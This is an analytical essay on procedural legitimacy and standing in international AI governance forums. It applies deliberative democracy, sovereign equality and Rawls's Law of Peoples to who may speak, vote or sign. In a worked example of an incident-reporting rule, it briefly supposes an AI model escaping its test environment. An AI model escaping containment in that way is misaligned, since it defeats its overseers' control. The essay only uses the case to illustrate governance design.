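# Procedural Legitimacy and Equal Standing in International AI Negotiations

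## Who takes part in talks on frontier AI, and what legitimacy and standing mean

International talks on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current AI systems, bring together governments, the companies that build those systems, and intergovernmental bodies such as United Nations agencies. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and other governments and agencies have since set up many more forums. *The Company They Keep* (Behram, 2026) notes that the G7 group of industrial democracies courted AI executives as guests in June 2026, after treating them until recently as subjects of regulation. Some participants answer to voters, some to shareholders and some to other governments, and a few speak only for themselves. Can a fair procedure put them on an equal footing, or must each first show that it has a right to speak for the people it claims to represent?

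The AI for Good Global Commission first met in July 2026. The *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*, published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, names President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as co-chairs. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's secretary-general, is the permanent vice-chair. If each gets the same speaking time at a meeting, they are equals in the discussion, since each can argue, propose a text and object to someone else's. But they differ in what they can commit to an agreement. Kagame can commit a state, which can pass and enforce laws. Benioff can commit Salesforce, within limits set by its board and the law, but no other company. Bogdan-Martin can assign ITU staff to tasks that the member states have approved, but cannot commit those states. The three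 also answer to different people. Rwandan voters could remove Kagame, though he won 99% of the vote in 2024, Salesforce's board could remove Benioff, and the ITU's member states elect its secretary-general.

*Procedural equality* means that every participant has the same rights in the process, whatever its nature or power. Equal speaking time is one example. *Standing* is a participant's recognised entitlement to speak, propose, object, vote or sign, and a participant can have some of these rights without the others. A *party* is a participant that can commit itself to the outcome, unlike an observer or someone whom the organisers only consult. In UN texts, governments have mostly kept that role to themselves. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that when member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed themselves to bring their digital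 laws into line with international law but only called on technology companies to respect human rights. The companies themselves made no commitment that anyone could later hold them to.

### Legitimacy as a right and as a belief

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that others have reason to accept, as distinct from the power to impose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces another usage, common in social science, to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime was legitimate if the people under it believed in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. Surveys measure this belief, which is more clearly called *perceived legitimacy*. Most people might trust an AI company to set safety rules, and the company could still have no right to set them. The belief and the right are still related. The political theorist David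 Beetham held that a power relationship is legitimate if one can justify it in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than that they believe in it.

Private firms decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, as Chesterman stresses, and everyone else lives with the results. This is close to what philosophers call *de facto* authority, which is power that people obey whether or not its holder has a right to it. Hardly anyone doubts that the firms have this power, but people disagree about whether they have a right to it and whether it should give them any standing in negotiations.

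Legitimacy is also different from getting the answer right. Philip Pettit, a philosopher of republican government, argues that a state can impose a just social order in an inappropriate way and be illegitimate for that reason. Similarly, a dozen engineers might write an excellent safety standard and still have no right to impose it on India.

One old answer to how anyone gains the right to decide for others is *authorization*, the act by which people, or a body they elected, give an agent that right. John Locke thought that individuals originally hold political authority and transfer it to a state by consent, and that a state loses that authority if it oversteps natural law. Thomas Hobbes required less, since he thought that people who fear for their lives can create a sovereign by a covenant among themselves, or by promising to obey a power that threatens them, so long as it then protects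 them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz did not require consent. He argued that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. These disagreements matter for AI talks because a government that took power by force can have authority on Hobbes's account but not on Locke's, and a company that understands its models better than any regulator might claim authority on Raz's, at least on technical questions.

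For a delegate, the issue is *internal legitimacy*, a party's right to speak and make commitments for those it claims to represent. This right depends on how they choose the party, control it and hold it to account. William Edmundson argues that if being an authority involves claiming a certain power, then being a legitimate authority involves claiming that power truly. He proposed this formula for states, but it applies fairly well to delegates, who all claim to speak for somebody and are legitimate if that claim is true.

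It is less clear how strict the test for legitimacy should be. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) sets out a scheme for grading AI governance arrangements, in which the top mark for legitimacy requires democratic authorization through a deliberative legislative process. An arrangement fails if it exercises something like governmental authority without democratic authorization and private actors make the decisions without answering to the people affected. A UN forum would probably receive a middle mark, because the scheme marks down delegation to non-democratic actors and many UN members are not democracies.

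### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists also classify legitimacy by the stage of a decision it comes from. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in 1999, distinguished *input legitimacy*, which depends on who has a say, from *output legitimacy*, which depends on whether the resulting rules solve the problem. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added *throughput legitimacy*, which depends on what happens in between, including whether the process is efficient, whether decision-makers answer for their decisions, whether citizens can get the information, and whether organised groups can reach the drafters. Schmidt uses Abraham Lincoln's phrase to link input to government "by" and "of" the people and output to government "for" the people, and adds government "with" the people for throughput.

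The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a reasonable claim to input legitimacy, at least among states. Every member state has a seat in the General Assembly and could have requested a vote on the resolution that created the Dialogue, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), but it passed without one. It is less clear how far this legitimacy extends to the people those governments represent.

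The rules for the scientific panel that the same resolution set up illustrate throughput legitimacy. The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to find the panel's 40 members through an open call with published criteria, required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. These rules concern the quality of the process, but they give the public no vote on the panel and cannot guarantee a good report.

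An agreement can have output legitimacy and almost no other kind. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). No other country had a say in the agreement, but people in many countries would benefit if the channel kept an accident from growing into a confrontation.

Scharpf thought that input and output legitimacy were both necessary, but concluded that the EU had to rely mainly on output because Europeans lacked the common identity that makes people accept being outvoted by one another. If that holds for Europe, it must hold more strongly for the world. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) calls throughput indispensable but no substitute for the other two. Fair procedure is largely throughput, so on this view a fair deliberative procedure would not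 settle the matter of standing by itself. Schmidt was writing about a union whose member states have elected governments, however, and many AI forums lack even that.

### Where each party gets its authority

Governments get their legitimacy from elections or from control of a territory and its people, and international forums rarely distinguish between the two. The G7 Research Group (2026) lists the Emir of Qatar, a hereditary ruler, among the leaders invited to the Évian summit, which France's elected president hosted.

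A company's authority starts with its owners, some or all of whom choose a board. The board appoints a chief executive who can sign for the firm. Some AI developers have added another layer. Anthropic, for example, created a trust whose members own no shares in the company but can choose some of its directors. A company's authority also depends on a state, because the company exists under some country's law. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described his firm to the G7 leaders as American and "governed by the laws of the United States", in remarks that appear in Axios' *New global order* (2026). People who accept a chatbot's terms of service have not authorized its maker to negotiate on their behalf, and neither have people who never use the product but whose jobs it changes.

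Intergovernmental bodies get their authority from treaties and from delegation by member states. The ITU, founded in 1865, has 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations as members, according to its *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Delegated authority has limits. The General Assembly confined its AI panel to non-military matters, asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and reserved the decision on whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The chain of delegation is also long, and what voters want can be lost at each step. Voters elect a parliament, which supports a government, which instructs a diplomat, who helps choose an agency head, who then meets a president and a chief executive.

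Individual experts have no such chain. The members of the UN panel serve "in their personal capacity", so their claim to be heard rests on what they know.

The European Union is an odd case because it is made up of states but also takes part in its own right. At Évian, the presidents of the European Commission and the European Council counted as G7 members alongside the leaders of France, Germany and Italy. In June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, in the same round as Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A resident of Berlin is therefore represented by two signatories to the same initiative. On Schmidt's analysis, people mostly vote and find representation at the national level, while the EU level provides consultation and results.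 Critics could still object that a single mandate is being used to claim two seats.

### Who may do what

What participants may do depends on the kind of seat they hold. A *signatory* signs a text and so becomes a party to it, even when the text is a nonbinding declaration, as it is for Pax Silica. A *co-member* has the same standing as the other members of a body. Executives are co-members of the AI for Good Global Commission, although the Commission produces "calls to action", according to the ITU's *About the Commission*, and these oblige nobody. An *observer* may attend and speak but not help make decisions. The dozen or more affiliate countries of Pax Silica seem to have roughly this role.

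A *speaker in a stakeholder session* is further from the decision and gets the floor at a set point in the programme. The UN Global Dialogue has such a session, which makes it a *multistakeholder process*, one in which companies, academics and civil society take part alongside governments. But the "common understandings" due in 2027 are to be agreed in intergovernmental consultations, which need only take others' contributions into account. Finally, a *consultee* sends in a view and waits for the outcome. The Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before it opened. Schmidt concedes that the categories blur here, since a group's submission can count as input if it conveys a constituency's concerns, as throughput if the group works inside the process, and as output if its advice becomes policy.

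The chief executives at Évian may well have had considerable informal influence, but they had no standing to decide. Although Axios described them as "treated as peers" of the heads of state, the G7 Research Group lists them under a separate heading, for one working lunch, and only the leaders adopted the summit's declarations.

In an open letter that appears in ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026), more than 45 organisations and experts ask for strong representation of civil society and academia on the AI for Good Global Commission. The *affected public* is a wider group, made up of the people whose interests a decision touches, whether or not they live under the authority that makes it.

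The table covers seven of the forums active in 2026. Most of its entries come from Tanner and colleagues, and the last also draws on *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

| Forum | Who decides or signs | Who else takes part, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Évian | Leaders of seven states and the EU | Partner and invited countries; international bodies; executives as lunch guests | Leaders' declarations |
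| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the EU | Affiliate countries attend; Taiwan endorsed the principles separately | Nonbinding declaration |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 member states | Companies, civil society and academics speak and send submissions | Co-chairs' summary |
| AI for Good Global Commission | About 44 members: national leaders, agency heads, executives and others | Civil society groups petition for more seats | Calls to action |
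| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatory states | Industry exhibits at the host conference | Founding agreement |
| APEC digital and AI ministerial | Ministers of member economies | Related forums and workshops run alongside | Planned joint statement |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | No other participant announced | Exchange of views; incident channel |

### Five positions and four disputes

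Five positions compete over what should give a participant standing in forums like these.

- Fair deliberation: if everyone may speak, object and demand reasons under the same rules, the procedure itself gives them equal standing, however unequal they are outside the room.
- Statehood: states alone can make international law, and they do so as sovereign equals, so companies and agencies may advise but should not decide.
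- Legitimacy at home: before a party negotiates for anyone, it must show that those people chose it, can control it and can hold it to account.
- Control over the technology: an agreement that the builders of frontier AI will not carry out is worthless, so they need standing that matches what they control.
- Representation at several levels: decisions about frontier AI pass through companies, national governments and international bodies, and the people affected need a voice at each of these levels.

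They disagree on four questions. The first is whether equal seats and equal speaking time offset unequal power. Those who trust deliberation need this to be largely true, while those who look to control over the technology expect it to be false. The second is whether anyone can check a party's right to speak for others without giving strong parties a pretext to exclude weak ones. Without such a check, the demand for legitimacy at home is hard to apply. The third is whether governments in fact carry the priorities of the people affected. If they do, the case for leaving decisions to states is much stronger, and a good part of the case for extra layers of representation falls away. The fourth is whether, where governments do not carry those priorities, citizens' assemblies can supply the missing representation. These are groups of ordinary people chosen by lot who study a question, deliberate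 and make recommendations.

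## The view that fair deliberation gives every participant equal standing

People who think a fair procedure can give a president, a chief executive and an agency head equal standing mostly draw on deliberative democracy, a school of political theory that bases legitimacy on public reasoning more than on voting. Its best-known source is Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who died in 2026. He asked how people can settle moral disputes when they no longer share a religion or tradition to settle them. His answer starts from the fact that they still argue. He thought anyone who argues in earnest already accepts certain rules, which are common ground even for people who agree on little else.

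Delegates to AI talks are in much the same position. Rwanda, Salesforce and the ITU have no common account of what makes a party legitimate, and a hereditary monarchy is unlikely to accept one based on elections. If delegates had to agree on an account first, they might never get to discuss AI. Agreeing on rules for the discussion should be easier.

### The discourse principle

According to Habermas's discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in a rational discourse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes discourse as argument that aims at a consensus based on reasons, which people turn to when their shared understandings have broken down. A deal is not discourse in this sense, so if a laboratory accepts a reporting rule because a ministry has promised it a contract, their agreement is no evidence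 that the rule is valid.

Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, gives four conditions for such a discourse. Nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded. All participants must have an equal opportunity to contribute. They must mean what they say. There must be no coercion, whether from outside or within, so that "nothing but reasons can tip the balance". Under an earlier list, which he borrowed from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, everyone may question or introduce any assertion and express their attitudes, desires and needs.

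None of these rules mentions office, nationality or election. Habermas found a rough precedent in the coffee houses and salons of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe, where readers first discussed novels and later the actions of governments. They treated rank as a private matter, so in theory a merchant's argument against a tax counted for as much as a nobleman's. In practice nearly all the participants were educated men with property, and critics say Habermas paid too little attention to how this public excluded workers and women.

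### From reasons to equal standing

The argument for equal standing has six steps.

1. In a fair deliberation, only reasons may count for or against a proposal.
2. The quality of a reason does not depend on who gives it.
3. So no contribution may count for more or less because of the contributor's office, nationality or source of authority.
4. Anyone who could make a relevant contribution may take part, with the same rights as everyone else to speak, propose, question and object.
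5. Standing consists of these rights and nothing more.
6. So a participant's origin is irrelevant to its standing.

The argument depends mainly on the fifth premise. The second may look weaker, because a speaker's origin often affects how far people believe them. When a laboratory reports that its model broke out of a test environment, listeners rightly take into account that the laboratory has the logs. But a defender can reply that the reason to believe the report is then the logs rather than the laboratory's origin, and that anyone may ask to see them.

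The claim that standing consists only of rights in the discussion is harder to defend, because people ordinarily take standing to include rights to vote and sign. If it does, the argument shows only that origin is irrelevant to part of a participant's standing. To show that origin is irrelevant to all of it, a defender has to hold that votes and signatures only record what participants have already settled by reasoning. That is nearly true in an ideal discourse, where everyone affected has taken part and agreed, but no AI forum comes close to that ideal.

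Habermas's rules also apply more clearly to people than to organisations. They give rights to every "subject with the competence to speak and act", a description that clearly fits Marc Benioff but less clearly fits Salesforce. The rules make the people in the room equal as speakers, but extending that equality to the organisations that sent them requires a further argument.

### Deliberation without a world parliament

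Habermas developed his theory of democracy for states. Citizens form opinions in an informal public sphere of associations, media and everyday argument, and a parliament turns some of those opinions into law. The world has no parliament, but John Dryzek, a political theorist, argues in *Global Democratization* (2011) that the basic principle still applies globally. In his view, legitimacy depends on whether those subject to a decision, or their representatives, have the right, opportunity and capacity to take part in deliberation that has consequences.

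That leaves the problem of finding representatives for billions of people who cannot all deliberate. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, suggest representing discourses instead of people. They use "discourse" differently from Habermas, to mean a shared way of understanding an issue, with its own assumptions about who can act, what motivates them, and what is at stake. Their opening example is the singer Bono, who claimed to represent Africans who had not asked him to. They think it makes most sense to see him as representing a discourse in which Africa is the victim of an unjust world and has a claim on the conscience of the wealthy.

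There are usually few enough discourses on an issue that all of them can be represented in one room. Dryzek and Niemeyer see no need to give popular discourses more seats, since the purpose is to hear every line of criticism. Proportional seats could even do harm, because a group that starts out leaning one way tends to become more extreme in that direction as its members talk.

To find the discourses and the people who best express them, researchers could use *Q methodology*. They ask perhaps several hundred people to rank 35 to 60 statements about an issue by how much they agree with them. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then groups the rankings into a few typical patterns and scores how closely each person fits each one. A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses this way. The person closest to "chastened democracy", which remained committed to democracy despite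 the country's political disasters, was a public relations manager who scored 70, where 100 would be perfect agreement. A student and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics tied at 60 for "authoritarian development". People like these would deliberate in a Chamber of Discourses, in groups of about 15 to 20.

A chamber on frontier AI might include separate discourses about catastrophic risk, a race between great powers, development in poorer countries, and jobs and rights. A minister and a chief executive who both thought in terms of the race could share a seat. The proposal would give ways of thinking equal standing, but it offers little to a company that wants a seat in its own right.

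The philosopher Joshua Cohen and the social theorist Charles Sabel start from problem-solving instead. They defend "directly-deliberative polyarchy", a system with many centres of decision. In each centre, the people who use a public service or live under a rule deliberate about it, and they must compare their choices with those of others who face similar problems elsewhere. In *Global Democracy?* they argue that political settings beyond national borders have multiplied and involve more than voluntary dealings between states.

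Their approach does not need a single global people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* points out that the idea of democracy as rule by the people leaves open who the people are. A system with many centres can have different participants for each problem. *Global Democracy, Without the State*, a set of course notes that draws on Cohen and Sabel's work, gives labour standards as an example. Certified monitors would audit firms and report to an umpire made up of international organisations, campaign groups and trade union confederations. The umpire would check the monitors and publish the results, which journalists and consumers could use to press firms for improvements. Groups would join such a system to offer their views on how to solve the problem, not only to defend their members' interests.

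The notes also concede that deliberation is not democratic in itself, because closed, private bodies can deliberate too. Ministers and AI executives could reason well together in private, under equal rules, while excluding everyone else. Transparency and freedom of speech and association would help, but the notes leave open how equal people's opportunities for influence would then be.

Management scholars Palazzo and Scherer (2006) give the fullest version of the argument for companies in *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation*. They think companies used to win acceptance because people took them for granted or expected to benefit from them. Both attitudes depended on national laws and fairly uniform expectations, but a company operating in many countries faces conflicting laws and moral demands. It must therefore increasingly rely on *moral legitimacy*, which comes from people's conscious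 moral judgments about it. It earns this by giving good reasons in public and accepting better ones from others, and cannot get it through public relations or lobbying.

Palazzo and Scherer add that companies already do political work, such as setting and enforcing labour and environmental standards, so they should justify themselves as political actors do. *Toward a Political Conception of Corporate Responsibility* (Scherer and Palazzo, 2007) bases this role on Habermas's theory of democracy. An AI laboratory would earn moral legitimacy in this sense if it published its safety tests, answered its critics and changed a release plan when those critics were right.

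However, this gives a company less than equal standing. Palazzo and Scherer define legitimacy as something people perceive and ascribe, which is closer to perceived legitimacy than to a right to decide. A company's duty to justify itself to the public also doesn't give it a right to make rules for the public. Palazzo and Scherer admit that activists often refuse to join such discussions because they fear the company's power will determine the outcome, and that pressure, not deliberation, made sweatshops a public issue. The theory cannot settle whether argument can outweigh power in real talks, because that is an empirical question.

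### An example: a rule on reporting AI incidents

Suppose a state, an AI laboratory and a UN agency are discussing a draft rule that would require developers to report serious incidents to an international registry within 72 hours. An incident might be a model escaping its test environment, or someone using a model to help carry out an attack.

The state wants an exemption for national security. Its delegate may propose one but cannot justify it simply by invoking sovereignty. The delegate has to explain what harm a report would do, such as revealing a weakness in a power grid before engineers had fixed it, and accept that this reason covers only similar cases. The delegate also may not hint that a laboratory will have trouble with its export licences if it objects.

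The laboratory objects that 72 hours is too short, because first accounts of an incident are often wrong. The other participants may ask for evidence, such as how often the laboratory's early findings have changed. If its real worry is that reports would frighten investors, it has to say so, because participants must mean what they say. The others can then consider whether confidential reports would help. The laboratory may not threaten to move abroad or to withhold its models from countries that support the rule.

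The agency would like to run the registry. It has to explain why it could protect and analyse the reports better than, say, a network of national regulators, because a mandate from its member states does not show that it would do the job well. It also has to be open about its interest in a larger budget.

They would all have to admit anyone else with something relevant to contribute, such as a small developer with nobody on duty at night or a hospital harmed by an earlier failure. They could then test the draft against Habermas's *principle of universalization*, which requires that everyone concerned be able to accept, without coercion, the rule's foreseeable consequences and side effects for each person's interests and values. So both the small developer's staffing costs and the hospital's need for early warning matter.

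The group might agree to a brief notice within 72 hours and a full report after 60 days, with a delay for details that would help attackers. If Cohen and Sabel had designed the forum, countries might try different deadlines and then compare how often investigators found the cause.

The source of each participant's authority hardly matters until they want to put the rule into force. At that point, the state needs approval from its legislature and the agency needs approval from its member states, while the laboratory can make promises only for itself.

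### Who decides who may take part

Someone has to choose the participants in a fair deliberation. If the organiser chooses them, they owe their standing to the organiser. If the participants in an earlier deliberation chose them, someone had to choose those earlier participants, and so on without end. Fair deliberation therefore cannot be the source of every participant's standing.

Habermas might reply that nobody needs to choose who takes part, because entry is open to all who could make a relevant contribution. But someone has to judge what is relevant, and a rule on frontier AI could affect billions of people. Habermas lets participants speak for absent people by imagining their point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people could then stand in for everyone, and that a real discussion would have little advantage over one person thinking alone.

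Dryzek and Niemeyer propose a scheme in which researchers do much of the choosing, and they acknowledge that it risks empowering "an unaccountable social scientific elite". They suggest two safeguards: the people who best fit a discourse could select its representative, and citizens could question the researchers in hearings. The discursive representatives could not run these hearings, because they would be assessing the procedure that had selected them, so Dryzek and Niemeyer would draw the questioners from the larger pool of people surveyed. This is sensible, though it still depends on someone's decision about whom to survey.

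A more promising approach lets a forum begin with an imperfect list of participants, as long as anyone left out can challenge the list and get a reasoned answer. The organisations that asked for more civil society seats on the AI for Good Global Commission made such a challenge, and on this view the Commission owes them either seats or good reasons for refusing.

But a forum needs some principle for judging these challenges. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say, which would include both the laboratory and the hospital in the example. Under the *all-subjected principle*, only those who must obey the rule are owed a say, which would include the laboratory but probably not the hospital. Habermas's principle refers to those affected, while Dryzek writes of those "subject to a collective decision". Delegates can debate which principle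 is better, but they have to apply one, at least provisionally, to decide who joins the debate, so some claims to standing come before any procedure.

### A good reason and the authority to commit

Suppose a graduate student correctly points out that the draft incident rule misses failures during training, and the delegates change the text. Her argument deserved the same attention as a minister's, but that does not give her the right to sign for a country. Anyone can give a valid reason, but a commitment has to come from someone who has the power to carry it out and, if it binds other people, the right to act for them. David Estlund, an American philosopher, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge.

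Habermas holds that participants have equal rights within argument, but that these rights do not govern their relations outside it. He writes that there is "no direct route from discursively achieved consensus to action". He also sets a stricter test for law, the *principle of democracy*, under which a statute is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a lawmaking process that is itself legally constituted. Most AI forums have no citizens in this sense and at best a weak legal basis, so the claim that deliberation alone gives every party full standing goes further than Habermas did.

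If everyone affected really agreed, for good reasons, nobody would be left to dispute anyone's authority, as a defender of this view might point out. But in practice delegates do the agreeing, and their agreement counts for absent people only if those people authorized the delegates or have some other control over them. This is why critics such as Hussain and Moriarty, writing about companies, and Erman and Furendal, writing about AI, look beyond the discussion itself.

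No voters can punish a discursive representative, so Dryzek and Niemeyer offer a substitute. The representative must keep speaking in terms that make sense within the discourse, and must justify any change of mind in those terms. An environmentalist who stops talking about the intrinsic value of nature and mentions only its economic benefits would probably fail this test. The test constrains what representatives may say, but only weakly, since nobody can remove those who ignore it. Dryzek and Niemeyer also suggest that a Chamber of Discourses might have "perhaps even final authority" in international settings that lack other representative institutions. But the lack of such institutions does not by itself give the chamber a right to that authority.

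The argument works better without the fifth premise. Its defenders can then claim that fair deliberation gives everyone equal standing to speak, propose, question and object, while the right to vote or sign depends on authority from outside the deliberation. Even this would change existing forums a good deal. At the UN Global Dialogue, for example, a company or a patients' group could challenge a sentence in the governments' draft "common understandings" and get a reasoned reply, although only governments would adopt the text.

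### Whether a fair procedure must also find good answers

Philosophers disagree about why a fair discussion should make its result more legitimate. Fabienne Peter defended a purely procedural answer in *Democratic Legitimacy* (2009). On her view, a decision is legitimate if it comes from a process that treats people fairly, both as political equals and as sources of knowledge. The decision does not also have to meet a standard of correctness independent of the process.

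Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that fairness is not enough to make a procedure legitimate, because a coin toss is fair. He thinks a legitimate procedure must also tend to produce better decisions than chance, and that this claim must be justifiable on grounds acceptable from every reasonable point of view. The procedure's decisions can then bind people even when the decisions are wrong, much as a jury's verdict does. A pure proceduralist can answer that a coin toss is unfair to people who have reasons to offer, because it takes no account of those reasons.

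A fair discussion of the incident rule could end with a deadline of one year, by which time most laboratories would have deleted the logs. On Peter's account, the rule could still be legitimate. Estlund could tolerate one such mistake, but in his view a forum that kept making them would lose its claim to be obeyed. His view seems more convincing here, because whether investigators can find the cause of an accident after a year is a matter of fact.

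It also gives less support to equal standing. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite Estlund for the point that a deliberative forum need not mirror the population, and one can extend that point. A court lets the accused speak at length but does not put them on the jury. Similarly, a forum might give the laboratory's engineers more time than anyone else because they understand the logs, and still deny the laboratory a vote on how soon it must hand over those logs.

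Pure proceduralism has the advantage where people disagree about what a good answer would be. For example, how much secrecy the public should accept in return for earlier reports depends on how one weighs trade secrets and security against people's interest in knowing what went wrong. The case for hearing everyone on the same terms is stronger on such questions, although laboratories may well say that they know best if the aim is to find the right answer. Most AI rules mix these questions with technical ones, and the parties will no doubt argue about which is which.

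## The view that standing comes from statehood

Fair deliberation can show who deserves a hearing, but it cannot give them the right to vote or sign. International law mostly derives that right from statehood.

### Equality that ignores the regime

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". *Sovereign equality* means that states have the same basic legal rights whatever their size, wealth or form of government. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, as each did in the Assembly of the League of Nations (Knowledge Ecology International, *Voting rights in treaties*, 2024). The equality is incomplete, since the Charter gives five states permanent Security Council seats with a veto.

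This view deliberately leaves out how a government rules at home. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, and the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational Scientific and Cultural Organization* contains a similar ban to protect the "fruitful diversity" of its members' cultures and schools. The UN's credentials rules cover who may speak for a state, and do not require that its citizens chose that person. The founders made one exception in 1945, when they agreed to keep out regimes that Axis troops had helped to install, which meant Franco's Spain. Spain joined in 1955, while Franco was still in power.

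Defenders of the principle first argue that it helps keep the peace. If a government's standing depended on its character, its enemies would have one more excuse to attack it, and it would have little reason to keep rules others made without it. The governments that most alarm their neighbours are often the ones whose agreement matters most. China and the United States could hardly have agreed on a channel for AI incidents if either had first required the other to change its constitution.

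Defenders of this view also point to the nineteenth century, when strong states did judge weak ones. European powers reserved full legal standing for countries they considered "civilized", and they benefited from this test by using it to justify colonies and, in China and Japan, treaties that exempted Europeans from local courts. A small country today cannot threaten anyone with sanctions, but it can vote and refuse to sign agreements.

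A fair test of regimes would need an impartial judge, but no world court has the power to grade constitutions. Other governments would have to do it, and they have allies to protect and rivals to embarrass. A defender of sovereign equality can accept that some governments are better than others and still oppose letting them grade one another, on the grounds that it would make things worse.

### Rawls on decent peoples

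The American philosopher John Rawls argued on moral grounds for treating some non-democracies as equals in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He wrote of "peoples" instead of states because he rejected the traditional powers of sovereigns to go to war for advantage and to treat their own populations as they please.

Rawls imagines representatives of peoples choosing principles for their dealings with one another without knowing how large, populous or strong their own people is. Since any of them might represent a weak people, they choose equality. One of their eight principles is that "Peoples are equal and are parties to the agreements that bind them." Rawls first applies this thought experiment to liberal democracies, then argues that representatives of "decent" peoples would accept the same principles.

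A decent people has no aggressive aims. Its laws secure basic human rights, including subsistence, personal property, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. Those laws impose real moral duties on everyone in the territory, and judges sincerely believe that the laws serve the common good. The government need not hold elections, but it must consult people through the groups they belong to, allow them to dissent and give dissenters a serious answer. Rawls's example is an invented country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people of other religions worship freely and have a say.

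Rawls thinks liberal peoples should treat Kazanistan as an equal because refusing would itself be intolerant. He adds that refusing would cause bitterness, and that a decent people is more likely to reform if others respect it. He also thinks peoples can be equals even when their own members are not. For example, a government can consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals, although the first is a hierarchy and the second is not.

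But Rawls does not give every society full standing. *Outlaw states*, which wage aggressive war or violate human rights, have no claim to toleration, and other peoples may put pressure on them and in grave cases intervene. *Benevolent absolutisms* respect human rights and may defend themselves, but they lack full standing because they are not well-ordered: they give their people no meaningful role in political decisions. Other peoples owe help to societies too burdened by poverty or their history to become well-ordered.

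In talks on an AI incident registry, Kazanistan would therefore have the same vote as Canada. One can also extend the thought experiment to representatives who do not know whether their people host a frontier laboratory or merely buy access to its models. They would be unlikely to let the host countries set the rules. But Russia would lose its equal standing because it invaded Ukraine, even though a registry might badly need its reports.

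Rawls also names no court that could decide which states are outlaws, so his view still lacks a judge. His argument gives defenders of statehood a good reason not to demand democracy as a condition of standing. They have to rely on the arguments from peace and the lack of a judge to defend the standing of governments that don't meet his standard.

### The states missing from earlier AI talks

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted how many states had taken part in seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. These included the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, the Bletchley Declaration, and the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Only the seven members of the G7 had taken part in all of them, while 118 states, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, had taken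 part in none.

The choice of initiatives made a lopsided result likely, because several belonged to groups with restricted membership. The 118 states also had a say elsewhere, for example when UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Still, the finding supports the complaint that most states had no part in drafting rules that might shape the products their citizens use. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue that single countries struggle to constrain AI that crosses borders, yet none can escape its effects. They want a framework centred on the UN.

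That count is now out of date. All 193 UN members could take their seats at the Global Dialogue in July 2026, and the UN's scientific panel has members from all five of its regional groups. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership" in June 2026. More states now have somewhere to speak, though some of this may not last, since the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

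### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further and promoted a permanent body of states. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories at the end of July. 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, cite a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman for a total of 38 by 9 November.

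The members include elected governments, such as those of Brazil and South Africa, and one-party states such as Cuba and Laos. Many had taken part in AI talks before. Brazil, China and Indonesia, for example, endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019. China's legislature was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

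WAICO's membership rules follow the statehood view closely. Article 10 opens the organisation to all states and sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application (Magliveras 2026). The member states sit on the Council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. So the members could presumably turn a country away without giving a reason, whereas any UN member has a right to join UNESCO. Limiting membership to states also excludes Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but which most governments do not recognise as a state.

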